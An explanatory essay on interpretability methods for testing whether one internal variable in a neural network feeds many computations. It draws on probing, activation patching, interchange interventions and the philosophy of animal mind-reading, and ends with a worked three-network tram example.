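# Testing whether one internal variable in a neural network feeds many computations

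## Latent variables, readers and heuristics in a trained network

A trained neural network often has to perform many kinds of computation that depend on a fact its input doesn't state. Such a fact is called a latent variable. For example, a network that continues game transcripts is given a list of moves, and the position those moves produce is a latent variable that determines which moves are legal next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations behind a network's outputs, want to know whether a network works out such a variable once and uses the result for every kind of computation, or handles each kind separately. One way to find out is to count and test the parts of the network that depend on a single internal encoding of the variable.

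Suppose someone asks a language model how far Lyon is from Warsaw, in what direction, and what country it is in. The model may hold one encoding of Lyon's location that three later computations use: one calculates the distance from Warsaw, another calculates the direction, and a third checks the location against national borders. Or the model may hold three separate associations, linking the pair of city names to "about 1,400 kilometres", the same pair to "south-west", and Lyon to France. Both models can give the same correct answers. An experimenter can distinguish them by trying to move the stored location of Lyon to Portugal. In the first model, all three answers should change and still agree with each other. The second model has no stored location to move. Each kind of question is a query, and a component whose output depends causally on the encoding is one of its readers. The fan-out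 of an encoding is the number and variety of its readers and of the queries they serve.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, built a controlled version of this situation. Seven geometric tasks, including distance, compass direction and angle, turn the coordinates of 5,075 real cities into training text. The text contains city identifiers and answers, as in dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769, but never the coordinates themselves. Every task is a function of the same coordinates, so a network that recovered them could use them for all seven. But training scores only the answers, so it does not directly reward using one set of coordinates for every task.

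### How a transformer passes information

Most of the networks studied in this field are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, moves in a game) and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. In GPT-2 XL this vector has 1,600 entries, and 48 layers update it in turn.

A standard layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions: a head scores the current position and the earlier ones for relevance, turns the scores into weights, and adds to the current position a weighted mix of what it found. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position alone. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. The numbers in the middle are the MLP's neurons. If h is the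 residual stream when it enters the layer, then

h′ = h + Attn(h), and h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The attention heads and the MLP each add to the vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this the standard way of looking at transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the full equation, in which the residual stream at any layer equals the initial token embedding plus the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs. A vector u added by layer 3 is therefore still a term in the sum at layer 30.

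Later layers read from the residual stream by taking inner products. A neuron in a later MLP has a weight vector w, and its input, w·h, is a sum with one term for each earlier write. One of those terms is w·u. If it is far from zero, the neuron responds to what layer 3 wrote. Another neuron ten layers later can also have weights that line up with u, and the architecture doesn't limit how many neurons do. *Talking Heads*, an analysis of two language models, found that the models write features into small subspaces of the residual stream and that later layers read them.

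Information flows only to later layers, and only to the same or later positions, so a head in layer 3 cannot use what layer 5 computed, even at an earlier token. A later component can also cancel the message by writing −u. Each layer rescales the stream's vector before reading it, and many signals share its 1,600 dimensions, so a reader picks up some interference along with the term it responds to.

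### Features, and two tools for finding them

Many neurons do not stand for a single concept, and the same neuron often fires for several that look unrelated. Interpretability researchers therefore work with features, which are usually directions in the space of activations. A feature's strength is the inner product of the activation vector with its direction. Under the definition that Barez and colleagues adopt, a feature's activation must both predict the presence of its concept and be causally relevant to that concept. According to a leading hypothesis, called superposition, networks represent many more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly.

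A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network used to separate such overlapping features. It re-describes each activation vector h as a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds h from the list. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of the entries, ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where D is the rebuilding step and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, which researchers label by looking at the inputs that activate it. Two of the method's known faults matter for any count of readers. A concept can appear as several near-duplicate features, and a general feature can fail to activate where a more specific one has absorbed its direction. In either case, one encoding may look like several, each with fewer readers than the whole.

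A sparse autoencoder describes a vector at one place in the network, while a transcoder describes a step of computation by learning to predict an MLP's output from its input through a similar sparse list. Each transcoder feature has an input side, the pattern that makes it fire, and an output side, the vector it adds, so transcoders are well suited to tracing how features affect one another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The paper uses these transcoders to build attribution graphs, which map the influence of features on one another for a single prompt. When the team replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with its largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on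 only about half of the test prompts.

### What a probe establishes

The oldest of these tools is the probe, a small classifier or regressor trained to predict some variable from a network's activations. A linear probe computes only Wh + b, where h is the vector of activations. If it predicts the latitude and longitude of cities that were not in its training data, the activations contain information about location.

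It is tempting to conclude that the network uses that information. The step is invalid, and the city example shows why. Take a network on a flat map that stores, for every city, nothing but its squared distances to three reference cities a, b and c. For a city at point p,

|p − a|² − |p − b|² = 2p·(b − a) + |a|² − |b|².

The terms in |p|² cancel, which leaves an expression linear in p. A second such difference, using c, fixes the other coordinate, provided the three reference cities are not on one line. A linear probe would then recover every city's location exactly, even though the network stores a table of distances and does not use locations.

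A probe can also succeed by detecting a different variable that correlates with the one being tested. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category, which may succeed because the activations encode which word it is, and the word largely determines the category. A probe with hidden layers may also compute the variable itself from information that the network never combined. Researchers guard against this by training the same probe on random labels and reporting how much better it does on the real ones. This control tests whether the probe's success comes from its own capacity to fit labels, but not whether the network uses the variable.

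Information that survives to a network's last step may still have no effect on its answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example. Let the correct label Z be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the network's scores for the two labels be 0 and Z − 2. The second score is then −2 or −1, which reveals Z, but the first score is always larger, so the network always answers "0". *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work with a similar result in full-sized models, where probes recovered the right answer from the activations of models that had produced a wrong one.

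To show that a network uses a variable, an experimenter has to intervene. The basic method is activation patching, which means saving an activation from a run on one input, pasting it into a run on a second input, and measuring the change in output. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) applied it to arithmetic prompts in four language models. For the prompt "226 − 68 =", the experimenters first run a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". They then run the subtraction with the output of a single attention head or MLP replaced by its output from the addition, and check whether probability shifts from 158 towards 38. If it does, that component carries information the answer depends on. In Llama3-8B, very few heads passed this test, and each of those copies an operand or the operator to the final position, where the middle and late MLPs build the answer.

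A null result is weaker evidence than a positive one. When patching doesn't change the output, the information may still matter, because a second encoding elsewhere can preserve the answer.

### World models and bags of heuristics

The debate behind these methods is about what a network learns from predicting sequences. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, and described two possibilities. The network could memorise "surface statistics", or it could learn a model of the process that generates the sequence. Here, a world model means an internal encoding of the state of the situation that the network uses to produce its outputs. Some authors do not require the network to use the encoding. Park, for instance, counts a network as having learned a world representation if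 some probe recovers the coordinates from its activations, a test the distance table above would pass.

A bag of heuristics is a collection of many independent rules, each valid in a narrow range of cases, whose combined effects determine the output. The clearest example comes from the same arithmetic study. One neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B fires on subtractions whose result falls between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. On "226 − 68 =", it fires along with neurons that follow other rules, and the model outputs 158 because together they raise that number's score the most. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough in the middle and late layers to get the sums right, though none of these neurons carries out the subtraction method taught in school. Their automatic procedure matched 91%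 of the neurons to a recognisable rule.

Behaviour alone is a poor guide to which of the two a network has. Vafa and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. The most accurate one chose legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map the team reconstructed from its outputs was tangled, and they concluded that the model was very far from recovering the real one. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), examined the same model's internals and found a feature for nearly every intersection. They then shifted the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its destination and checked whether the next move reached the destination from there. It did in at least one trial for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. One success per intersection is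 a lenient standard, but the result is evidence that the model uses the encoded position, which a probe cannot provide.

Their results also complicate the idea of a single stored state, because the model relies on different encodings to determine which turns are legal and which way to go. The intersection feature raises the scores of moves that are legal at that spot. A separate feature, a "goal compass", encodes the bearing from the taxi to its destination and favours moves in that direction. With the compass removed, the model still made legal moves but was much worse at reaching distant goals.

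### How a variable is computed and who reads it

Discussions of world models often conflate two questions. The first is how the network computes an encoding, such as that of Lyon's location or the taxi's current intersection. Researchers can study this by altering earlier components and measuring how the encoding changes. The second is which later components depend on the encoding, and for which queries. To study that, they alter the encoding itself and measure the effects later in the network.

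Whether a network computes a variable with heuristics and whether many computations use that variable are separate questions, because the residual stream sums the vectors written to it. A network might have a hundred crude rules for locating cities. One fires when the text mentions the Rhône, another on French-looking spelling, and a third on the name of a local football club. Each adds a small vector, pointing roughly towards where such cities lie, to the part of the stream that holds location. Their sum, z, comes from a bag of heuristics rather than an algorithm. Yet the components that compute distance, direction and country all receive z, without a record of which rules contributed to it, so editing z changes all three answers together. Conversely, a network could derive a city's coordinates by an exact method but write them where only the distance computation reads, and answer "France"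 from a memorised label.

Finding heuristics upstream of a variable does not settle whether many computations use it. In a small example from the arithmetic study, some neurons respond to only one operand. These neurons are heuristics, but their output often feeds later processing instead of directly promoting an answer.

Keeping the questions apart also helps locate a fault. Beckmann and colleagues tested the Manhattan model on trips much longer than those in its training data, and 8.5% of the rides included an illegal move. In about a quarter of those moves, the signal for the true intersection had weakened until the feature for another intersection became the most active. Later computations worked as usual but used the wrong intersection, so they promoted turns that were legal there. Strengthening the signal for the true position removed more than half of the probability on illegal moves.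 The fault lay in how the model had computed its position on those rides, whereas Vafa and colleagues, working from the outputs, had attributed it to the model's map.

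## Why many readers are evidence for one internal variable

Psychologists worked on a version of this problem long before anyone could look inside a trained network. They could observe what happened to an animal and what it did next, and had to decide whether the many links between the two ran through one internal state.

### Thirst as an intervening variable

The standard example comes from the psychologist Neal Miller, who studied thirst in rats. A rat seeks water after being deprived of it for some hours, being given dry food, or being injected with a salt solution. Experimenters can measure three responses: how often the rat presses a bar to get water, how much it drinks, and how much bitter quinine they must add to the water before it stops drinking. Linking every treatment directly to every response takes nine links. If each treatment instead raises a single internal quantity, thirst,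 and each response depends on thirst, six links are enough. Thirst is then an intervening variable, an unobserved quantity that stands between causes and effects.

In *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?* (1996), the primatologist Andrew Whiten took up the example to ask when an ape that reacts skilfully to others' behaviour counts as reading their minds. He treated a mental state that the ape attributes to a rival, such as "sees the banana", as an intervening variable in the ape's thinking. Many cues about the rival could feed into that one category, and the ape could use it to make many predictions about what the rival will do.

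With m causes and n effects, direct wiring takes m × n links and an intervening variable takes m + n. The difference is

mn − (m + n) = (m − 1)(n − 1) − 1,

so the variable saves links only when (m − 1)(n − 1) is greater than 1. With ten causes and ten effects, it cuts 100 links to 20. With two of each it saves nothing, and with a single effect it always costs one link more than direct wiring.

The six-link arrangement also rules out patterns that the nine-link one allows. If a salt injection and a night without water produce the same level of thirst, they must have the same effect on all three measures. Suppose the injection doubled the rats' drinking and left their bar pressing unchanged, while dry food did the reverse. Nine separate links could fit that result because each can have any strength, but a single thirst variable could not.

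Simplicity alone does not show that the variable exists, because neither evolution nor training has to produce the simplest wiring. The philosopher of science Elliott Sober therefore looked for observations that would differ depending on whether the variable exists, first in *Black box inference* (1998) and then in later works.

### One response and two

Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, compares chains with forks. In a chain, a stimulus S changes an internal variable, which changes a response R. An experimenter who records only how often R follows S cannot tell this chain from a direct link between S and R, or from a longer chain with two internal variables. In a fork, one internal variable affects two responses, R1 and R2. The data can distinguish a fork from two separate links, one from S to each response, because the two structures predict different correlations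 between R1 and R2.

Suppose an experimenter treats 1,000 rats identically and the treatment makes exactly half of them thirsty. The experimenter then tests whether each rat presses the bar and whether it drinks slightly bitter water. In each test, independently, a thirsty rat has a 90% chance of responding and a rat that isn't thirsty has a 10% chance. On average, 0.9 × 0.9 × 500 = 405 of the thirsty rats and 0.1 × 0.1 × 500 = 5 of the others do both, for a total of 410. If there is no shared variable and the treatment gives each response a separate 50% chance, an average of 250 rats do both.

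| | Both responses | Bar only | Bitter water only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared variable | 410 | 90 | 90 | 410 |
| Two separate links | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

In both rows, 500 rats press the bar and 500 drink the bitter water, so we can't distinguish a shared variable from separate links by counting either response alone. But a rat that presses the bar has an 82% chance of also drinking the bitter water if there is a shared variable, and a 50% chance if the links are separate.

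The correlation disappears among rats in the same internal state. Of the thirsty rats, 90% drink the bitter water whether or not they pressed the bar. Statisticians say that the common cause "screens off" its effects from each other. Glymour, in *Learning Causes*, gives the example of smoking, which once caused both yellowed fingers and lung cancer. The two are correlated in the population but independent among people who smoke the same amount. He adds that making everyone wear gloves would keep their fingers clean without changing lung cancer rates. This point about interventions matters later for networks.

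In the rat example, the test can miss a shared variable if the responses are noisy or if thirst doesn't vary among rats that receive the same treatment. If each response follows the variable with probability q, and the variable is equally likely to take either value, the correlation between the responses is (2q − 1)². This is 0.64 when q is 90%, but only 0.04 when q is 60%, which a small experiment would miss. If the treatment made every rat thirsty, 810 of the 1,000 would show both responses, the same number as if the treatment caused each response through a separate 90% link.

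Sober's proposed experiment applies this to chimpanzees. Alicia Melis and colleagues had let chimpanzees try to steal food from a human competitor. In one task the animals preferred reaching through an opaque tunnel to reaching through a clear one, and in another they preferred opening a quiet trapdoor to opening a noisy one. A chimpanzee could have learned a separate rule for each task, or it could have a single belief about what the competitor will notice. Sober suggests giving the same animals both tasks in quick succession. If one belief drives both choices, an animal that picks the opaque tunnel should be more likely to pick the quiet trapdoor, even with the equipment held fixed. If the rules are separate, the first choice should not help predict the second.

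### Counting parameters in the food experiments

Sober's other argument uses the number of adjustable parameters in a model. He applies it to experiments by Brian Hare and colleagues, in which a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee competed for food. Dominants usually take whatever food they can and punish challengers. In the first experiment, one piece of food lay in the open and another behind an opaque barrier, where only the subordinate could see it. Subordinates tended to go for the hidden piece, but showed no such preference when the barrier was transparent. In later versions, they went for hidden food more often when the dominant had not watched the experimenters hide it.

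In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, Sober gives two models of these results. The unified model has two parameters, the probability that the subordinate takes food when it believes the dominant did not see it and the probability when it believes the dominant did. The disunified model has six parameters, a pair for each of three physical circumstances: whether an opaque barrier stands in the way, whether a transparent barrier does, and whether the dominant was present when the food was put down.

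More parameters nearly always mean a closer fit to the data at hand, so fit alone would favour the disunified model. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike proved that, under fairly general assumptions, an unbiased estimate of how well a model M will predict new data is

log Pr(data | L(M)) − k,

where L(M) is the model with its parameters set to the values that fit the existing data best, and k is the number of parameters. Sober's two models differ by four parameters. With natural logarithms, the disunified model therefore scores higher only if it makes the observed choices more than e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as the unified model does. Every further experiment that needs its own pair of parameters raises that bar, provided the unified model can cover the new result with its original two.

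Sober is clear that the score estimates predictive accuracy, not truth. When data are scarce, a simplified model known to be false can score higher than a true one. A better score for the unified model is therefore a reason to use it to predict chimpanzees' behavior, but only indirect evidence about what happens in their heads. To estimate the parameters, Sober also assumes that the physical set-up completely determines what the subordinate believes. The correlation test can't make this assumption, because the belief would then never vary while the set-up stayed fixed, and the two responses would show no leftover correlation.

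### What the common variable represents

Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk, two psychologists sceptical of chimpanzee mind-reading, drew the opposite conclusion from parsimony. A chimpanzee cannot observe another's mental states. To work out that a dominant chimpanzee has not seen the food, it must first register the barrier, the direction of the dominant's eyes and other visible cues. On their view, a mind-reader therefore does everything a behaviour-reader does and then makes one more inference. Fitzpatrick, in *The Primate Mindreading Controversy*, points out that the two sides measure parsimony differently. Povinelli and Vonk count kinds of representation, and mind-reading adds one. Their opponents ask whether chimpanzees use one general concept in every experiment, and by that measure a collection of separate rules is less parsimonious.

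Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, raises the more serious difficulty for Sober that a behaviour-reader could have a unifying concept too. Andrews suggests "detection", in the sense that litmus paper detects acid without having a mind. A chimpanzee may have learned that it keeps its food when it stays behind a rock, and also when it suppresses its food call. It could classify both as "not detected" and then choose the opaque tunnel and the quiet trapdoor for the same reason. Its choices would be correlated just as a mind-reader's would, and its model would need no more parameters. The correlation test can distinguish one variable from two, but not "the competitor will notice me" from "the competitor will detect me", because both hypotheses put a common variable in the same place.

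Hayley Clatterbuck agrees that Sober's approach fails to answer the sceptics. Sober used the Akaike score to compare scientists' models of the chimpanzee. Clatterbuck's *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015) applies the same criteria to the chimpanzee's own models of other animals' behaviour, and argues that mind-reading models give the chimpanzee an adaptive advantage. The logic of the score suggests that this is because a subordinate has to predict dominants' behaviour from a limited number of past encounters, and a model with fewer parameters is less likely to fit chance features of those encounters. This gives a reason why animals might come to have a common variable at all. But if only the number of parameters matters, a variable meaning "detected" would bring the same advantage as one meaning "seen".

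Clatterbuck's reasoning applies to neural networks more easily than Sober's does, because a network is itself a model fitted to limited data. A network that stores Lyon's location once can learn it from questions about distance and then use it to answer questions about direction. Training could therefore plausibly produce one stored location that many computations share, but a large network also has room for thousands of separate associations, and training may leave them in place.

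The difficulty Andrews raises is part of a wider problem about representation. Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, illustrates it with cows. People recognise cows by how they look, sound and smell, so the human concept of a cow matches that bundle of cues more reliably than it matches cows. A horse disguised convincingly enough, with mooing sounds and the smell of manure, would fool everyone. A sceptic could say that people never represent cows, only cow-like appearances. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, similarly distinguish tracking a property from representing it. For example, an animal can avoid toxic food by representing only its smell. In The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind"*, Butterfill concedes that an intervening variable need not be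 a mental state, since something an animal swallows can also link one behaviour to another.

As a remedy, Buckner proposes in the same discussion asking whether the animal can keep learning new cues for the same state. No fixed list of cues explains that ability. We can similarly ask whether a new nickname for Lyon, introduced in a prompt, sets the same internal variable in a language model as the city's name does.

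Finding many readers can therefore establish that a common variable exists, but determining what it represents takes further work. Suppose editing one variable in a language model changes its answers about a city's distance, direction and country together. The variable might encode location, or it might encode something like "French-speaking region", which is a fair guide to location within Europe. Quebec City separates the two candidates because it shares Lyon's language but lies across an ocean from it. An experimenter can look for such cases, but counting readers won't identify them.

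### From correlated responses to direct edits

A network differs from a chimpanzee in one way that weakens Sober's test and in another that makes a better test possible. The test is weaker because a network normally computes the same activations every time it runs on the same input. With the input fixed, nothing varies, so two outputs cannot show a correlation. The experimenter has to fix something less specific than the input, such as the true state. In a board game, for example, many different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and a network may represent that position correctly after some of them and wrongly after others.

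If several queries read one encoding, an error in that encoding should produce matching mistakes in all of them. For example, a language model that places Lyon near Lisbon should give Lyon's distance from Warsaw as about 2,750 kilometres, its direction from Warsaw as west-south-west, and its country as Portugal. Suppose a model gets each of these three questions wrong for 5% of cities. If the errors were independent, all three answers would be wrong for about one city in 8,000. If every error came from a misplaced location, all three would be wrong for one city in 20. The content of the errors matters even more than their frequency, because separate faults are much less likely to produce three wrong answers that fit the same wrong place than three unrelated ones.

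Matching errors are only behavioural evidence of a shared variable. Glymour's rule that a common cause screens off its effects from one another holds only when the analysis includes every common cause, and the input and training data can introduce others. A model asked about "Paris" in a story set in Texas may give the distance, direction and country of the French capital because three separate associations all respond to the same ambiguous word. An error in the training text about a small town could also corrupt several stored facts at once. The absence of matching errors is inconclusive too, since each reader can add its own mistakes to a correct shared value.

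Researchers can avoid most of these problems by editing the variable directly, which the chimpanzee experimenters could not do with their animals' beliefs. They leave the prompt about Lyon unchanged and overwrite the suspected encoding of its location with the one for Lisbon. The new value doesn't depend on the prompt, so an ambiguous name or a difficult input cannot explain why several answers change together. If only the distance changes and the country stays France, the edit has reached a feature that only the distance query uses. Researchers can repeat the edit with the encoding found through each query and record the effects on all the queries in a table called the transfer matrix.

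As with Glymour's gloves, changing a component that lies after the split, such as one that only turns location into distance, should not affect direction or country. If it does, the experimenter has misidentified the component, or the edit has disrupted the network more broadly.

The location of the edit also matters. The input affects every answer in any network, so changing it can't show that the answers depend on a shared internal variable. Replacing "Lyon" with "Lisbon" in the prompt changes all three answers even in a network with only separate associations, since each association starts from the city's name. Editing the earliest encoding of the word does much the same. This is why Miller's diagram has several causes as well as several effects. A variable that stands for the city's location should receive the same value from "Lyon", from "the city where the Rhône meets the Saône" and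 from a passage that describes the place without naming it. If many components read an encoding but only one word can set it, the encoding may only record that word.

### High fan-out without a world model, and the reverse

An encoding that responds to many inputs and has many readers may still not belong to a world model. For example, a feature might be active when a sentence has just ended, whether with a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. Later components might use it to capitalise the next word, lower the chance of another punctuation mark, and make a new subject more likely. One edit to the feature could change all these predictions consistently, so it passes the test for a common variable. But it encodes a fact that is explicit in the text, whereas a world model, in the sense used here, encodes the situation behind the input.

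Adding more readers would not change that. The location of Lyon differs from the end of a sentence in the kind of variable it is and the kind of queries it serves. Questions about distance, direction and country all concern a situation that the prompt doesn't state, and their answers constrain one another. For example, no city is both in France and 2,750 kilometres west-south-west of Warsaw. When an edit changes such linked answers and they remain consistent with one another, the simplest explanation is a shared variable that encodes the situation.

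A world model does not always need high fan-out either. A network trained only to give the distance between any two of Park's 5,075 cities may use a single group of neurons to do so. Yet it could store each city's coordinates, 10,150 numbers in all, and calculate any of the 12.9 million possible distances from them. It would then be using an internal encoding of where the cities are to produce its outputs, even though it answers only one kind of question. By Miller's arithmetic, a variable with a single effect saves no links. Here, the network stores fewer numbers because it reuses each city's coordinates to calculate distances to thousands of other cities. A count of query types would not include this reuse.

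If a network was trained to answer only one kind of question, the evidence has to come from something other than the number of question types. An experimenter could move one city's encoding and check whether its distances to all the other cities change as geometry requires. Low fan-out is therefore weak evidence against a world model in such a network. It is stronger evidence when the network was trained on many kinds of question about the same state and an edit still changes the answer to only one.

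## Defining sharing and choosing the variable, the queries and the controls

Before overwriting Lyon's location with Lisbon's, an experimenter has to decide what would count as sharing the location, which part of the activations to overwrite, which questions to ask afterwards, and which answers should stay the same. A careless choice can make separate features look like one variable, or hide a variable that many computations use.

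### Four senses of sharing

The claim that several queries share a variable can mean four things, each stricter than the last. The weakest is that the variable can be decoded whenever the network answers any of the queries. For example, one probe recovers Lyon's location from activations recorded during distance questions and another recovers it during country questions, but the two probes may rely on entirely different directions.

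A stricter claim is that the same direction encodes the variable for every question, so that a probe trained on distance questions also works on country questions. In many experiments, the prompt format guarantees this. If the question comes after the description of the situation, it can't affect the activations at the description's tokens, so those activations are the same for every question. A probe that works there for one question must therefore work for all of them.

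An even stricter claim is that the same activation causally drives every query, so that one edit changes all the answers consistently. An encoding that meets this standard is a shared representation.

The strictest claim is that the same downstream components read the encoding for every query. For example, one attention head might move Lyon's location to the end of the prompt, where the distance, direction and country computations all begin. That head is the encoding's only direct reader, although it serves three queries. In another network, three heads might each move the location for a single query. This second network fails the strictest standard because its routes separate earlier, but both networks use one shared variable for all their answers.

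### Harding's criterion of use

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. A successful probe is enough to meet the first criterion, but it doesn't show that the network uses the information. To show use, Harding requires an edit that removes the information, leaves everything else alone, and makes the network's output worse.

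Both parts of that edit are difficult. Nobody knows in advance how the later layers decode the property, so the edit has to reduce the information available to every successful probe that could plausibly decode it as they do. It also has to leave other properties intact. In Harding's example, a language model fills the gap in "The man with the children … at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". If the model uses whether the nouns are singular or plural, removing that information should make the two verbs about equally likely. But an edit that also disrupted the model's analysis of the sentence could produce the same result. Harding therefore asks that probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions before and after the edit.

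Misrepresentation matters because it explains failures. If an activation holds the wrong value, moving it towards the true one should improve the output. This happened when Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the taxi's true intersection. If the variable is shared, one such correction should fix the answers to several queries.

Harding defines use relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats this as a weakness of Harding's criteria as a general account of representation, and also rejects the misrepresentation criterion. But the relativity is convenient for a test of sharing, because the experimenter can treat each query as its own task and check whether the same activations meet the use criterion for all of them. A more serious limitation is that an experimenter who removes information can predict only that answers will get worse, whereas one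 who replaces Lyon's location with Lisbon's can predict what each new answer will be.

### Interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. Researchers write down an algorithm, match each of its variables to a part of the network, and check that changing a variable affects the algorithm's output in the same way that changing the matching part affects the network's. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory for neural networks.

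The usual change is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with an explicit algorithm to predict the result. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the base, and replaces an internal value with the one from another input, the source. In the paper's main example, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. For the base (triangle, triangle; triangle, square), the answer is "false" because only the first pair matches. In the source (square, triangle; triangle, triangle), the first pair doesn't match. If the algorithm runs on the base but uses the source's result for the first pair, neither pair counts as a match and the answer becomes "true". A network that implements the algorithm should also switch to "true" when the experimenter gives the corresponding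 neurons their values from the source.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests on which network and algorithm agree:

IIA = average over b and s of 1[N(b; R ← s) = A(b; Z ← s)].

Here N(b; R ← s) is the network's answer to base b when its part R is set to the value it takes on source s. A(b; Z ← s) is the algorithm's answer to b when its variable Z is set in the same way. The term 1[…] is 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 if not. A score of 100% means the algorithm describes the network exactly on the tested inputs, and a lower score means the description is approximate.

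The score needs a baseline because an edit that does nothing would still score 56%. With three equally common shapes, a random pair matches a third of the time, so the base and source agree on whether the first pair matches in (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9 of tests. In those tests, the algorithm predicts no change. Scoring only the tests in which the predicted answer differs from the original one avoids this problem.

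The hypothesis that one variable Z mediates queries 1 to K can now be stated exactly. The algorithm computes Z = f(x) from the description x, then answers query k with g_k(Z, c_k), where c_k is whatever else the question mentions, such as Warsaw. The network fits the hypothesis if it has one part R such that, for every query k, base b and source s,

N_k(b; R ← s) = g_k(f(s), c_k).

R has no subscript k, so it must be the same part of the network for every query. If the experimenter could choose a different part for each query, a network with K separate features would pass. The right-hand side contains f(s) but not f(b), so the base city's location should not affect the answer once R holds the new value. A network that also used a memorised link from "Lyon" to "France" could fail on the country question.

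R is usually a direction or a small subspace rather than a set of neurons. A method called distributed alignment search finds it by training. In the one-dimensional version that Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, used, the edit replaces the base activation h_b with

h_b + (h_s·a − h_b·a)a,

where h_s is the source activation and a is the learned direction, taken here to have length 1. The result matches the source along a and the base in every other direction. The network's weights stay fixed while training adjusts a until the edited network gives the answers that the algorithm predicts.

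### An illustration: three networks with the same answers

Three small hypothetical networks answer questions about a tram passenger. The line has ten stops, numbered 0 to 9. Each prompt gives the stop where the passenger boarded and the number of stops ridden. Their sum, the current stop, is the latent variable. The queries are how many stops remain before stop 9, which fare zone the passenger is in (A for stops 0 to 4, B for 5 to 9), and which side the doors open on (left at even stops, right at odd ones). All three networks store a stop as a list of ten numbers, with a 1 in that stop's position and 0s elsewhere.

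The one-variable network computes a single list, which all three queries read. The local-features network works out the stop three times and stores a separate list for each query. The two-copy network stores two lists, *a* and *b*. Each query computes a weighted sum of the two lists and picks the stop with the highest total. The distance query weights *a* by 3 and *b* by 2, while the zone and door queries weight *a* by 2 and *b* by 3.

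Without intervention, the networks give identical, correct answers, and a probe can read the stop perfectly from any of the lists. To tell the networks apart, the experimenter takes a base in which the passenger is at stop 6 (three stops remaining, zone B, left) and a source in which the passenger is at stop 3 (six remaining, zone A, right). For each query, the experimenter finds the single list whose replacement changes that answer, replaces it with the source's version, and then asks all three questions. The results fill the transfer matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the share of tests in which editing the encoding found with query i changes the answer to query j as predicted. In these networks, every entry is 0 or 1.

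| Network | Encoding edited | Distance | Zone | Doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variable | Found with distance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Found with zone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Found with doors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three local features | Found with distance | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Found with zone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| | Found with doors | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two copies | Found with distance (list a) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Found with zone (list b) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
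| | Found with doors (list b) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | Both lists together | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every query in the two-copy network reads list a, the list found with the distance query. But editing only list a doesn't change the zone and door answers, because list b still holds stop 6 and outweighs list a by 3 to 2. The local-features network gives the same result, so an experimenter who made only this edit would wrongly conclude that list a is used only for distance.

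Editing both lists in the two-copy network changes all three answers, but so does editing all three lists in the local-features network. Deleting one list distinguishes the networks, because the local-features network can't answer the distance question without its distance list, while the two-copy network still answers every question correctly after losing either of its lists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) calls this overdetermination, meaning that several causes are each sufficient for the same behaviour, and argues that it is common in neural networks. Because of it, a simple version of Harding's test would wrongly find that the two-copy network uses neither list.

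The matrix has to start from one query at a time, as the local-features network shows. Its three lists, taken together as R, satisfy the equation for a shared variable. A whole layer of almost any network would also satisfy it, because replacing everything at once has the same effect as replacing the input.

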